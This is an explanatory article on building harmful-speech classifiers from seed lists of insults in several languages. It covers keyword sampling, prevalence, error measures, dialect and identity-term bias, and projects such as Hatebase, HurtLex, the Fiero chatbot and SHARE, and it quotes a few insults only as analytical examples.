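# Building harmful-speech classifiers from lists of insults in languages other than English, and the biases that follow

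## What a seed list does in building a harmful-speech classifier

A harmful-speech classifier is a computer program that estimates whether a written post contains hate speech, an insult, a threat or bullying. Social media companies use these programs to remove posts or pass them to human moderators, and researchers use them to measure how much abuse circulates and whom it targets. The programs learn from thousands of posts that people have marked as harmful or harmless. Because harmful posts are rare, most builders look for them through keyword sampling. They draw up a seed list of insults and other telltale words, then search a platform for posts that contain at least one of them.

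A seed list is convenient, but it determines which harmful posts go into the training data. The finished classifier may also flag posts just because they contain listed words, such as friends swearing at each other or a harmless sentence that names a minority. Much of the best evidence about such errors concerns English, although builders rely on lists most heavily in languages with few other resources.

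### How a builder makes a classifier

Researchers first collect posts, mostly from Twitter (now X), which for years gave them easy access to its data. In *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, Vidgen and Derczynski (2020) counted Twitter as a source for 39 of 63 public datasets. Annotators then label the posts. For *AfriHate*, a collection of tweets in 15 African languages, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) had native speakers mark each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral, and kept the label that most of them chose.

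The builder then trains the classifier, usually by starting from a language model that already encodes the general patterns of a language and adjusting its internal numbers until it gives high scores to posts labeled harmful and low scores to the rest. Nobody tells the program what makes a post harmful, so it picks up whatever features of the text go along with the label. If a swear word predicts the label well, the program can rely on that word.

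The builder sets a score threshold above which the program flags a post. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful posts but also flags more harmless ones. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, tested public classifiers on tweets in eight languages, including English, and found no threshold that did well at both catching hateful tweets and leaving harmless ones alone. The scores were still useful for ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top-scoring 3.2%, so human reviewers could start there.

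Finally, the builder tests the classifier on held-out posts, which are labelled posts not used in training. These normally come from the same collection as the training posts. If a word search produced that collection, the test also lacks the posts the search missed, and a good test score does not measure how well the classifier handles them.

### Hate speech and offensive language

Before any of this, someone has to define the labels. The most important distinction is between hate speech, which attacks people for belonging to a group, such as an ethnic, religious or sexual minority, and offensive language, which is abusive, profane or insulting without attacking a group. In *HateDay*, a dataset of random tweets, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) give "Venezuelans are useless" (translated from Spanish) as an example of hate speech and "Stop spewing rubbish, fool" (from Nigeria) as an example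 of offensive language.

What counts as hate speech varies by country. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026) note in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* that American free-speech law protects it, while many other countries single out speech that targets minorities in ways that incite violence or unrest. Myanmar had no national definition when Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues (2022) set out to label Burmese Facebook posts for *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts*. They compared definitions from the United Nations, the platforms and other researchers, and adapted one.

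The share of positive examples in a dataset can depend heavily on whether offensive language counts as hate speech. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, built a widely used English dataset from tweets containing terms in Hatebase, an online lexicon of words that internet users had identified as hate speech. They told annotators that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hateful. *HateCheck* (2020), which reused the data, reports that 5.8% of the 24,783 tweets are labelled hateful, 77.4% offensive and 16.8% neither. A builder who counts only hateful tweets as positive examples therefore has 5.8%, while one who also counts offensive tweets has 83.2%. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), a comparison of datasets in 14 languages, counts offensive posts as non-hate.

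Offensive posts are also more common than hateful ones in everyday traffic, by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese in *HateDay*. A classifier that confuses the two will therefore make most of its mistakes on offensive posts.

### What random posts cost

Prevalence is the share of all posts on a platform that are harmful. The 2026 audit by Tonneau and colleagues measured the prevalence of hate speech by sampling tweets at random, without regard to their words. It used 30,000 tweets in each of eight languages, all from 21 September 2022. On average, 0.29% were hateful. French had the highest share, at 0.60%, followed by Turkish at 0.50%. The share was 0.19% in English and 0.11% in Portuguese.

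Three annotators judged each of the 240,000 tweets, making 720,000 judgements in all, and found 706 hateful tweets. At 100 tweets an hour, the deliberately slow rate that the audit assumes for moderators, that is about ten hours of work per hateful tweet. The 30,000 Portuguese tweets included 32 hateful ones, far too few to train a classifier on.

Other counts differ, partly because their definitions do. *HateDay* used tweets from the same day and found that 0.7% were hateful on average across languages and countries, but it also counted attacks on political groups. In German, where such attacks made up as much as 66% of the hate, its figure is 1.0%, compared with the audit's 0.25%. *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) found that 0.16% of random tweets from Nigeria, mostly in English, were hateful and 1.6% were offensive. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building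 Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites a figure of 0.9% for personal attacks in 37,000 randomly chosen English comments.

Abuse is much more common in training datasets than it is online. In the 63 datasets that Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed, 36.7% of the content was abusive on average, whereas they put the prevalence online at probably under 1%. The gap exists mostly because dataset builders search for abusive content.

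### Keyword sampling, step by step

The builder begins by compiling the list. In English, the builder can merge published lexicons. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) started from several, including one of 958 profanities and another of 1,650 abusive words. Cleaning the merged list is harder, because lexicons also contain words that are mostly harmless, such as "India". The method later extended its list with words of similar meaning, so leaving "India" in would have added the names of other countries. It removed such generic words before that step, along with words that were not English. Many other languages have no lexicon worth merging, so builders ask experts or ordinary speakers for words.

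People also misspell, stretch and disguise insults, and a search for the dictionary form finds none of those variants. Some languages add their own difficulties. Moroccan Arabic appears online in both Arabic and Latin script. Burmese has no fixed rule for putting spaces between words, and Nkemelu and colleagues point out that many people in Myanmar type in Zawgyi, a font outside the Unicode standard, so a single word can have two digital forms.

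Once the list is ready, the builder uses it to query the platform, then removes duplicates. In one English corpus of racist and sexist tweets, *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018) found that about 30% of the hate tweets were retweets. Copies add no variety, and when one copy is in the training data and another is in the test data, the test score is too high.

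Annotators label the remaining posts, and much of what they label is usually harmless. In a pilot by Muhammad and colleagues, most of the Hausa tweets gathered with hateful and abusive keywords were neutral. The final dataset can contain little hate speech. Nkemelu and colleagues worked with eight native speakers of Burmese in the months before Myanmar's 2020 election, and their dataset contains 226 posts of hate speech.

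The last step is to add harmless posts, so that the classifier also trains on ordinary conversation. *Offensive Language and Hate Speech Detection for Danish* (2019) used 113 terms to find offensive Reddit comments, then filled the rest of the dataset with a random selection of the remaining comments.

An invented example shows what the procedure does to the numbers. Take 1,000,000 posts, of which 0.5%, or 5,000, are harmful. The list matches 60% of the harmful posts and 2% of the harmless ones:

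- 3,000 harmful posts enter the sample (60% of 5,000).
- 19,900 harmless posts enter with them (2% of 995,000).
- The sample holds 22,900 posts and is 13% harmful.
- 2,000 harmful posts contain no listed word, and no amount of labelling will bring them into the sample.

The only argument for keyword sampling, though a strong one, is that it leaves annotators with far fewer posts to read. They would have to read about 600,000 randomly sampled posts to find 3,000 harmful ones, compared with 22,900 posts sampled by keyword.

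In general, if *p* is the prevalence, *m* the share of harmful posts that the list matches and *h* the share of harmless posts that it matches, the harmful share of the sample is *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*h*). The ratio of *m* to *h*, here 30 to 1, determines how much the search concentrates harmful posts, but the share of harmful posts it misses depends only on *m*. A short list of vicious slurs can therefore have a high ratio and still miss most of the abuse.

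Adding posts to supply harmless examples recovers few of the 2,000 harmful posts that the list missed. Suppose the builder brings the sample to 30,000 by adding 7,100 random posts that the list did not match. Only about 15 of these will be harmful. Posts without a listed word then make up 0.5% of the harmful examples in the dataset, compared with 40% of harmful posts on the platform. If the builder assumes that the added posts are harmless and doesn't check them, those 15 will be mislabelled.

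A match rate of 60% may also be too high. *NaijaHate* searched Nigerian tweets using 89 hate-related words and 45 names of communities, and 33% of the resulting sample was hateful. In its random sample, 93.8% of the hateful tweets contained none of the search words. That estimate is imprecise because it rests on only about 50 hateful tweets, but even a match rate of 10 or 15% would be far below 60%. At a match rate of 6%, the list in the invented example would miss 4,700 of the 5,000 hateful posts.

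A common alternative is boosted random sampling, which starts with a random sample of posts and then adds posts that are likely to be harmful. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which annotators label the random posts first, and the words or user names in the harmful ones guide the search for more. Since 2019, researchers have compared the two approaches experimentally.

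### Counting the errors

In another invented example, a builder tests a finished classifier on 1,000 held-out posts, 100 of them harmful, and knows whether each post is in the standard variety of the language or a regional dialect.

| Posts written in | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard variety | 64 | 16 | 24 | 776 |
| Regional dialect | 16 | 4 | 16 | 84 |
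| All posts | 80 | 20 | 40 | 860 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, here 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of harmful posts that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags, here 40 of 900, or 4.4%.

The false positive rate by group applies the same calculation to each group's posts separately. It is 3% for the standard variety (24 of 800) and 16% for the dialect (16 of 100). A harmless post in the dialect is therefore more than five times as likely to be flagged as one in the standard variety. Neither the overall rate of 4.4% nor the recall, which is 80% for both varieties, shows this difference.

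Precision depends on how common harmful posts are in the test, which matters a good deal for list-built datasets. If the same classifier, with recall still at 80% and the false positive rate still at 4.4%, is run on the million posts of the earlier example, it flags 4,000 of the 5,000 harmful posts and about 44,200 of the 995,000 harmless ones. Its precision falls from 67% to about 8%.

Error rates would also change in practice. The classifier should wrongly flag a smaller share of harmless everyday posts, because they contain fewer insults than the harmless posts collected with a list, but it should miss a larger share of harmful ones, because they more often lack a listed word. The net effect has to be measured, and classifiers have generally done much worse in tests on everyday posts than in tests on the usual datasets.

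Company figures need the same care. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put wrongful removals at about one in ten pieces of content removed, and less than one in 1,000 pieces of content produced. The first figure concerns precision, while the second is close to a false positive rate because nearly all content is harmless. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put average precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the middle of 2026. These are global averages across all of Meta's rules, not only those on harmful speech, so they can hide bad treatment of one group, as the 4.4% in the table does.

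### Where bias enters

Bias can enter through the choice of words, through the draw of posts and through the labelling.

*Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, as Muhammad and colleagues found when their Hausa search returned many neutral tweets. A seed list that includes *aboki* therefore collects northerners' ordinary conversation. A list may also include the plain names of groups, such as Fulani, Igbo, Muslims and women in the Nigerian list, because builders want to find attacks that use no slur.

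Sampling posts with a seed list adds unintended distortions. Vidgen and Derczynski report criticisms that targeted searches miss misspelled posts and capture the habits of an unusual subset of users. Such searches also miss most implicit abuse, which contains no insult or swear word. They can even distort how a group's name appears when the name is not on the list. The sample includes posts that put the name next to a listed insult but leaves out most posts that mention the group in passing, so the name appears alongside insults more often in the dataset than on the platform.

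The rules given to annotators can undo the damage or make it worse. The Danish project decided to count any post containing profanity as offensive, which made labelling easier and more consistent. Davidson and colleagues told their annotators that an offensive word does not necessarily make a post hate speech. A classifier that flags every swear word will closely match labels of the Danish kind, so its score on test posts labelled the same way will look fine.

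Researchers have looked for three biases in the finished classifiers. Profanity bias is the tendency to flag a post because it contains a swear word, whether or not the post is harmful. Dialect bias is a higher false positive rate for posts in one dialect or regional variety than in another, such as the rates of 16% and 3% in the table. Identity-term bias is the tendency to flag harmless posts because they contain a word that names a group but is not itself an insult, such as "gay" or "Muslim". These biases can overlap. If speakers of a dialect use swear words casually, a profanity bias will also show up as a dialect bias.

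### Why smaller languages depend more on lists

English has the most hate speech data. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) found that English accounted for 39% of the available hate speech datasets in eight large languages, down from 100% in 2016. In 2020, Vidgen and Derczynski found no dataset for Russian, Farsi, Dutch or Finnish. A builder who has a dataset can train a first classifier and use it to suggest more posts to label. Without one, the builder needs another way to find posts to label, and a list of insults takes little more than a few conversations with native speakers to compile.

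Random sampling is also hard in these languages because it requires first finding posts written in them. Of the 15 languages in *AfriHate*, Twitter's data service recognised only Amharic and Tigrinya. Separate language-identification software often fails on African languages in social media, where people mix languages within a post or write one language in two scripts. Muhammad and colleagues therefore searched by keywords, common function words, hashtags, user names and locations, and trained their own identification tool. In such a search, a distinctive local word picks out both the language and the abuse.

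Annotators are also scarce. The big crowdsourcing sites had none for these languages, so the project had to recruit and train its own. It has too few to spend ten hours of labelling on each hateful tweet.

Even with the large random samples, a builder working in most small languages can only guess at the prevalence of abuse, and so cannot work out how much of it a list has missed. The 2026 audit covered only languages that already had a hate speech dataset, and the Nigerian tweets behind *NaijaHate* were 77% English, with Hausa and Yoruba at 1% each. In some places even written posts are scarce. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (Ndao et al., 2026) describes work on Wolof and Swahili in which software searches audio recordings for a fixed set of hateful keywords, as a quick first step where resources are severely limited.

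## Seed lists from experts and dictionaries, 2009 to 2018

Before anyone surveyed ordinary speakers, researchers wrote seed lists themselves or took them from online dictionaries of slurs. In some of the earliest work, which was on Japanese, volunteers first found harmful posts by reading, and researchers then compiled a list of words from those posts.

### School websites in Japan

Pupils at Japanese secondary schools used unofficial websites, mostly bulletin boards, to swap information about classes and tests, and some used them to insult classmates and teachers. After several victims of online bullying killed themselves, the education ministry published a manual in 2008 on handling such cases. School staff and members of parent-teacher associations had been patrolling the sites since 2007. They read the boards entry by entry, asked administrators to delete harmful entries and reported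 them to the police. The work was unpaid, slow and hard on the people who did it.

*In the Service of Online Order* (Ptaszynski, Dybala and colleagues, 2010) describes an attempt to automate part of the work of online patrols, in which people read entries to find harmful ones. The researchers had 2,999 entries from a real patrol and extracted 255 vulgar words, such as *kimoi* ("gross") and *uzai* ("annoying"), from the 1,495 that were harmful. Because people had found the entries by reading, the data could also include harmful entries that contained no insults.

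Japanese has no spaces between words, so a program must first split each sentence. The researchers needed the list partly because the standard program did not recognise much of the slang, and they added the 255 words to its dictionary. Pupils also varied their spelling, writing *kimoi* as *kimosu* or *kishoi*. To catch such variants, the system transcribed words into Latin letters and counted the single-letter changes between them. When it allowed two changes, only 58.9% of its matches were correct, because many insults are short and two changes can easily produce a different word. Removing drawn-out vowels and requiring the same first letter raised the figure to 85%.

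An automatic analysis found 149 vulgar expressions in the harmful entries and 8 in the harmless ones. Part of that difference comes from the labelling. Ptaszynski, Lempa and colleagues (2019) later explained in *Brute-Force Sentence Pattern Extortion from Harmful Messages for Cyberbullying Detection* that vulgar language was itself a reason to label an entry harmful. Entries were also labelled harmful if they disclosed someone's phone number or asked, even in a friendly tone, who a particular person was, and a list of insults will not find such entries.

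The 2010 classifier had a precision of 89% and a recall of 80% on a collection in which half the items were harmful. The researchers warned that the list would need constant updating because new vulgar words appear frequently.

### Scoring entries with nine words

In *Detecting Cyberbullying Entries on Informal School Websites Based on Category Relevance Maximization* (2013), Nitta, Masui and colleagues tried a list of nine words. They sorted the 255 words into the three types named by the education ministry and kept the three most frequent of each. The obscene words were "sex", "slut" and "fellatio", the violent ones were "die", "kill" and "hit", and the abusive ones were "annoying", "gross" and "ugly".

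An entry did not have to contain any of the nine. The method used a web search engine to measure how often the entry's own phrases appeared on the same pages as the seed words, in four steps:

1. A grammar program extracts pairs of related words. "Cute girl, but bad personality" yields "cute girl", "bad personality" and "bad girl".
2. For each pair *p* and each category *c* of three seed words, the search engine counts the pages with the pair, the pages with the seed words, and the pages with both.
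3. The pair's score for that category is log₂ [hits(*p* and *c*) / (hits(*p*) × hits(*c*))], a version of a standard measure of association called pointwise mutual information.
4. The highest score of any pair in any category becomes the score of the whole entry. The system ranks the entries and flags those at the top.

Suppose one phrase appears on 1,000 pages, 100 of which also contain the three violent words, and another appears on 100,000 pages, 1,000 of which also contain them. The share of pages with the violent words is ten times as high for the first phrase, so it scores log₂ 10, or about 3.3 points, higher. The method is appealing because it can pick up a phrase like "bad personality", in which neither word is an insult.

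Unusually for the time, Nitta and colleagues also checked how common harmful entries were. Over four days in January 2012, they counted 265 harmful entries among 2,222 on three school boards, about 12%. That is far above the rates of under 1% on Twitter, probably because the boards were small teenage gossip sites and the ministry's definition was broad.

Precision depended heavily on the share of harmful entries. On 2,998 patrol entries, half of them harmful, precision was about 90% for the top-ranked entries, at a recall of 10%. The researchers then drew five test sets of 500 entries, each with 60 harmful ones, to match the 12% on real boards. At the same recall, precision fell to nearly 50%. The system would find about six of the 60 harmful entries in each set and wrongly flag about as many harmless ones.

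Some false alarms came from phrases that were not rude. In one harmless entry, the writer said only that someone was "living outside of the prefecture". The entry scored high because the phrase also appears where bullies reveal a victim's address. Entries with only a name and a school ranked near the bottom, although the ministry's rules counted them as harmful.

### The same test two years later

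Early in 2015 the group repeated the experiment with the same seed words and 2,998 entries. Ptaszynski and colleagues reported in 2019 that the best precision had fallen from over 90% to under 60%. *A study on the effect of seed word selection*, a 2016 Japanese paper by Hatakeyama, Masui and colleagues, reported a fall from 90% to 64%.

The two papers explain it differently. Hatakeyama and colleagues suggest that new harmful words and coded slang were one likely cause. The 2019 paper reports that most of the information the method had extracted from the web in 2013 was no longer available, perhaps because the search engine ranked pages differently, patrols had gotten harmful pages deleted, or internet companies had tightened their rules.

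The second explanation fits the experiment better. The entries had not changed, so they contained no new slang. New slang could have lowered the scores only indirectly, if people elsewhere on the web had replaced the nine seed words with others. Nobody separated these causes. The re-test is good evidence that a score based on live web searches decays, but weak evidence that the seed words had become dated. It also did not measure how the list would perform on posts written in 2015, where new insults would matter most.

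Longer lists did not clearly work better. Hatakeyama and colleagues compared six lists of 5 to 21 words. The longest had the highest peak precision, but a list of five, including "die", "get lost", "maggot" and "scum", had the best balance of precision and recall. They also asked 15 people to rate 101 words. Only five words were rated plainly harmful by at least half of the respondents, and none of those was sexual, though a third of the original nine were. With these five as seeds, precision held roughly steady over the first 350 flagged entries, while with the 21-word list it dropped quickly. The survey was tiny, but it suggests that researchers' choices may differ from other people's. In an English article on the same project, Hatakeyama and Masui (2016) concluded that how the words were collected and filtered mattered more than their number.

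The 2019 paper replaced web searches with word patterns learned directly from the labelled entries. Its best version kept precision above 95% up to a recall of about 60%, again on the half-harmful collection. All nine seed words appeared among the learned patterns, so they had been sensible choices, but the labelled entries held much more information than nine words could. *Automatic Evaluation for Cyberbullying Detection Method based on Statistical Scale* (Arata, Masui and Ptaszynski, 2019) acknowledged that decay over time remained one of the group's unsolved problems.

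### Seventeen search terms on Twitter

In English, researchers started with the list. Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, published a dataset of racist and sexist tweets whose method many others copied. They first searched Twitter by hand for common slurs and other terms used about religious, sexual, gender and ethnic minorities. From the results they picked out terms that occurred often in hateful tweets, then used Twitter's search service to collect tweets over two months.

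The final list had 17 terms, only one of which was a racial slur. It included "feminazi" and "islam terrorism", the hashtags "notallmen" and "gamergate", and the plain word "immigrant". It also included "MKR", for the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, because viewers often posted sexist remarks about the women competing in it. Compiling a list like this requires knowing what people are arguing about online at the time, and dictionaries don't contain that information.

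The search returned 136,052 tweets, of which Waseem and Hovy labelled 16,914:

| Label | Tweets | Users who sent them |
|---|---|---|
| Sexist | 3,383 | 613 |
| Racist | 1,972 | 9 |
| Neither | 11,559 | 614 |

They labelled the tweets themselves, using 11 criteria that ranged from using a slur to defending xenophobia, and had a gender studies student review the labels. Agreement was high, and 85% of the disagreements concerned sexism. Some were about whether an insult to one contestant on the cooking show was sexist.

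They argued that the method collects difficult harmless examples along with the harmful ones. "Muslims" was among the most frequent words in the racist tweets, but the search also found a tweet arguing that a ban on Muslims entering a country would solve nothing. A classifier trained on both has at least a chance to learn the difference. The argument is reasonable, since a purely random sample would contain few such pairs. They also chose not to balance the classes, saying this kept the data as realistic as possible. That claim is much harder to accept, because almost a third of the labelled tweets were racist or sexist, far more than on Twitter at large.

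The search terms also affected what the classifier learned. It worked on short sequences of letters, and pieces of "sexist", "girl" and "Kat", the name of a contestant on the show, were among the best predictors of sexism. The best predictors of racism were pieces of "Islam" and "Muslim". Waseem and Hovy called this a sampling effect. Because all the racist tweets came from nine accounts, a classifier could also learn the habits of those nine people and appear to have learned to recognize racism. Others examined this weakness from 2019 on.

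A year later, for *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson and colleagues searched more widely. They used Hatebase terms to find 33,458 users, downloaded those users' past tweets (85.4 million in all), and randomly sampled about 25,000 that contained a listed term. At least three crowdworkers judged each sampled tweet.

Hatebase was a poor guide to hate speech. Annotators unanimously judged only 1.3% of the tweets hateful. Some tweets were in the sample only because Hatebase listed words such as "charlie" and "bird", which people seldom use hatefully. Davidson and colleagues published a trimmed version of the list and advised anyone who had to use a list to choose a short, precise one over a long one that catches more.

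But a shorter list misses more hate speech, and Davidson and colleagues' classifier already had trouble with hate that used other words. It missed 39% of the hateful tweets, and the hateful tweets it labeled harmless tended to contain no slurs or swear words. It was also unreliable on rarer kinds of hate, such as a call to deport Chinese people from Los Angeles. The team recommended looking for hateful training data without relying on particular keywords.

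### What Hatebase was for

Hatebase began in 2013 in partnership with the Sentinel Project, a Canadian non-profit that helps communities threatened by mass atrocities. The Sentinel Project regarded hate speech as a possible early warning of violence, and took it into account in its work in Kenya, Myanmar and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Hatebase's makers hoped companies and governments could use the list to moderate online conversations, and perhaps to predict violence in a region. They did not design it to build training data. They described labelling groups through language as one of the few measurable steps towards genocide.

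A list may be better suited to predicting violence than to picking out individual posts. A classifier has to get each post right, but a sudden rise in the use of a slur across a region could be informative even if many of the posts are harmless, as long as the harmless share stays about the same. Predicting violence was still only a hope, which Hatebase's makers worded cautiously.

Hatebase's *The Platform* advertised data in more than 95 languages and 175 countries, on slurs about nationality, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability and class. A word list can include a language and still miss hatred expressed in it, and a 2018 test in English gives some idea of how much. De Gibert, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum*, gathered posts from Stormfront, a large white nationalist forum, without using a word list. They sampled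 sections at random, drew posts evenly across sections and users, and labelled about 10,000 sentences, of which 11% were hateful.

De Gibert and colleagues then compared the forum's vocabulary with Hatebase's English list. The list contained 9.28% of the words in the hateful sentences and 6.57% of the words in the rest. The comparison is crude, because every sentence is full of ordinary words and the figures do not show how often people used the listed ones. Still, the difference is small for a dictionary of hate speech. The words most typical of hateful sentences on the forum included "ape", "scum", "savages" and "filthy", which have many innocent or merely rude uses. They also found ambiguous words in Hatebase itself, such as "bird" under gender and "trash" under social class.

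In 2022 the makers of Hatebase retired it to concentrate on other work. They deleted its user data and stopped supporting the API that let other programs query the list, but the website stayed online as an archive. The tweets that Davidson and colleagues selected using Hatebase's words, including "charlie" and "bird", still exist.

### Taking a list into another language

People building classifiers for languages other than English could create a new list, as Mubarak and colleagues did in 2017 with obscene Arabic words, or adapt an existing one. The best-known adapted list is HurtLex, published in 2018, which automatically extended a list of hurtful Italian words to more than 50 languages. It is a tempting option for languages that have no lexicon of their own.

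A word is often an insult in only one of its senses, and a translation may carry over another. Hatebase's English words include "bird" and "slag". "Bird" is British slang for a woman, but its usual French translation, *oiseau*, means only the animal. "Slag" is a British insult for a woman and also the waste from smelting metal. A German list that took the second sense would contain *Schlacke*, and a search with it would return posts about steelworks. Annotators would mark most of these harmless, so the mistake would mainly waste their time. But if a builder skips the annotators and treats every match as abuse, the mistranslation produces wrong labels.

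Choosing the right sense does not solve the problem either, because a literal equivalent may be mild in one country and vicious in another. Translation also cannot supply insults that exist only in the new language. For instance, translating an Italian list of hurtful words would not produce *aboki*, because it means "friend". Only people who know how Nigerians use the word could supply it. A later project asked speakers for their insults and compared the resulting list with HurtLex.

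## Asking speakers for insults, including young people, from 2019

In *SHARE*, Plaza-del-Arco, Parras Portillo and colleagues (2022) compiled 10,125 insults and swear words that Spanish speakers typed into a chatbot, then compared them with two other lists. The chatbot list contained 272 (54%) of the 502 terms that researchers had collected specifically for Spanish, but only 247 (8%) of the 2,933 Spanish words in HurtLex, the list that software extended from Italian. HurtLex also covers subjects such as disabilities and stereotypes, so it may include words that nobody would send as an insult. The gap is still wide enough to suggest that translation produces many words that Spanish speakers don't think of when asked for insults.

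Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues argued for asking speakers because people invent insults faster than dictionaries record them. The Royal Spanish Academy's dictionary has many insults, such as *ceporro* ("dimwit"), but Spanish speakers also make new ones by joining words, such as *caranchoa* ("anchovy face") and *carajaula* ("cage face"), from *cara* ("face"). Existing multilingual lists had few Spanish terms, with only 142 in Hatebase. Hateful vocabulary also depends heavily on culture and region, so the researchers wanted a list of words that the population uses. Writing one by hand would have been slow and expensive.

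Evidence from Hausa, a language of northern Nigeria and its neighbours, supports the point about translation. Adam, Zandam and Inuwa-Dutse (2023), in *Detection and Analysis of Offensive Online Content in Hausa Language*, gave common Hausa insults to Google's translation engine, which turned *dan iska* ("rascal") into "and iska" and *dan jaka* (roughly "son of a donkey") into "and jackets". They tested translation into English, but a tool that mistranslates these insults is also unlikely to produce them when a builder translates an English list into Hausa.

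### 113 terms from Danish Reddit users

In 2019 there was no public dataset of offensive Danish, and too few Danes used Twitter for it to be a good source. *Offensive Language and Hate Speech Detection for Danish* took its data from Reddit, a site made up of user-run discussion boards, and from the Facebook page of the newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*. Because language varies between platforms, the researchers wanted words from the site they were about to search, so they posted a survey on Reddit asking Danish speakers for offensive, sexist and racist terms. The survey produced 113 terms. The researchers did not report how many people answered or how old they were.

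The researchers found only 232 comments using the terms, or about two per term. Of these, 200 were on the board r/Denmark and 32 on r/DANMAG. They had collected only the comments under each board's most popular posts, which may be one reason for the low yield. To reach 3,600 comments, they added 2,568 other Reddit comments chosen at random and 800 Facebook comments, which they copied by hand because Facebook had recently closed its public pages to automatic collection.

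The finished dataset has 441 offensive comments, under a rule that counted any profanity as offensive. Even if all 232 comments found with the list were offensive, at least 209 of the 441 (47%) were found without it. Some of those were on Facebook, where nobody ran the search, so the figures do not show what share of offensive Reddit comments the list missed. The list selected only 6% of all the comments, so the survey was not the main source of the data and the list was unlikely to distort the rest.

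### A chatbot that invited insults

In July 2019, Spanish researchers released Fiero, a chatbot on the messaging app Telegram that goaded people into insulting it. Botella-Gil, who led the paper that introduced Fiero, wrote in *Progress in the Modeling of Violent Messages in Spanish Social Networks* that the conversations would provide material for automatic systems against cyberbullying and hate speech. Botella-Gil also cautioned that lists of insults alone are not enough to detect violent messages.

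GPLSI, a research group at the University of Alicante, has published a technical description of the bot, Fiero. It asked for the user's sex and age, then let the user insult it. It answered with stock replies, some tied to particular phrases. It stored each message with the sender's sex and age range, counted how often users sent each insult, and kept separate files for men, women, adults, minors and combinations of these, such as girls under 18.

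Radio, newspapers and national television made Fiero popular in 2020, and by 2021 it had received 164,467 messages:

| Sender | Under 18 | Over 18 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 5,922 | 51,917 | 57,839 |
| Male | 11,115 | 95,513 | 106,628 |
| Total | 17,037 | 147,430 | 164,467 |

Minors sent about 10% of the messages and males about 65%. Girls sent fewer than 4%. Because these percentages count messages, a few prolific users could account for a large share of any group's total. Users also stated their own age, and the process that GPLSI describes has no step for checking it.

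Insulting a bot is also different from insulting a person, because the user has no victim or quarrel and has every reason to be inventive. Having users insult a bot is a good way to collect many expressions quickly, but it does not show that anyone uses them to hurt people.

### From 164,467 messages to 10,125 entries

To turn the messages into a list, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues cleaned them automatically. They put everything in lower case, removed emojis, and shortened stretched words, so that *toonnnto* became *tonto* ("silly"). They deleted web addresses, numbers, written laughter such as *jaja*, and ordinary conversation such as *hola* ("hello"). They also deleted every message of more than three words, which they assumed was part of a conversation, and then removed duplicates. Five annotators judged the remaining messages.

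| Stage | One word | Two words | Three words | Longer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages received | 91,005 | 16,613 | 14,649 | 42,200 | 164,467 |
| Candidates after cleaning | 11,936 | 6,930 | 7,765 | 0 | 26,631 |
| Judged offensive | 5,888 | 2,447 | 1,790 | 0 | 10,125 |

Cleaning left 13% of the one-word messages but 53% of the three-word ones, most likely because many users sent the same common insults, while longer phrases were often one person's invention. Once duplicates were removed, an insult that thousands of people had sent counted once, the same as a joke that one person had made up.

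The annotators accepted an expression if it contained profanity or a direct or indirect attack on a person, group or thing. They rejected phrases with a verb, such as *eres idiota* ("you are an idiot"), because they wanted only the insult itself. They also usually rejected the names of foods and animals, except for a few that are common insults, such as *perro* ("dog") and *cerdo* ("pig"). Searches with the list will therefore return fewer irrelevant texts about food and animals, but will also miss insults that use the excluded names. Because the annotators accepted profanity that wasn't aimed at anyone, the list covers swearing as well as insults and is not a list of hate speech.

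All five annotators labelled the same 4,000 candidates to measure how well they agreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.79 overall, 0.82 for two-word expressions, 0.81 for three-word ones and 0.64 for single words. Single words, which make up 58% of the finished list, were presumably harder because they came without context. The annotators then divided up the remaining candidates, about 85% of the total, so only one person decided whether to include each of those.

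SHARE comes mostly from adults, and adult men sent more than half of the messages. Under-18s may have contributed many of its entries, but the published figures by age cover only the raw messages. Since Fiero filed minors' messages separately, SHARE's makers could extract a list from them, which would be more useful for studying bullying at school than the combined one. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues instead matched the whole list against existing comments on posts by young Spanish influencers.

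### Crowdsourced words in African languages

For *A Multilingual Dataset for Offensive Language and Hate Speech Detection*, Aliyu, Wajiga and Murtala (2024) crowdsourced offensive and hateful keywords in Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo from ordinary speakers in Nigeria. Three linguistics lecturers validated the keywords, which the researchers then used to download 5,000 tweets in each language.

A word that an expert confirms is an insult can still be a poor search term. The published samples include the Igbo words for goat, dog and sheep, which the Spanish rules would mostly have excluded, and the name of the armed group Boko Haram. Igbo speakers use animal names as insults, but a search for *ewu* ("goat") will also find people talking about livestock, and a search for Boko Haram will find news reports.

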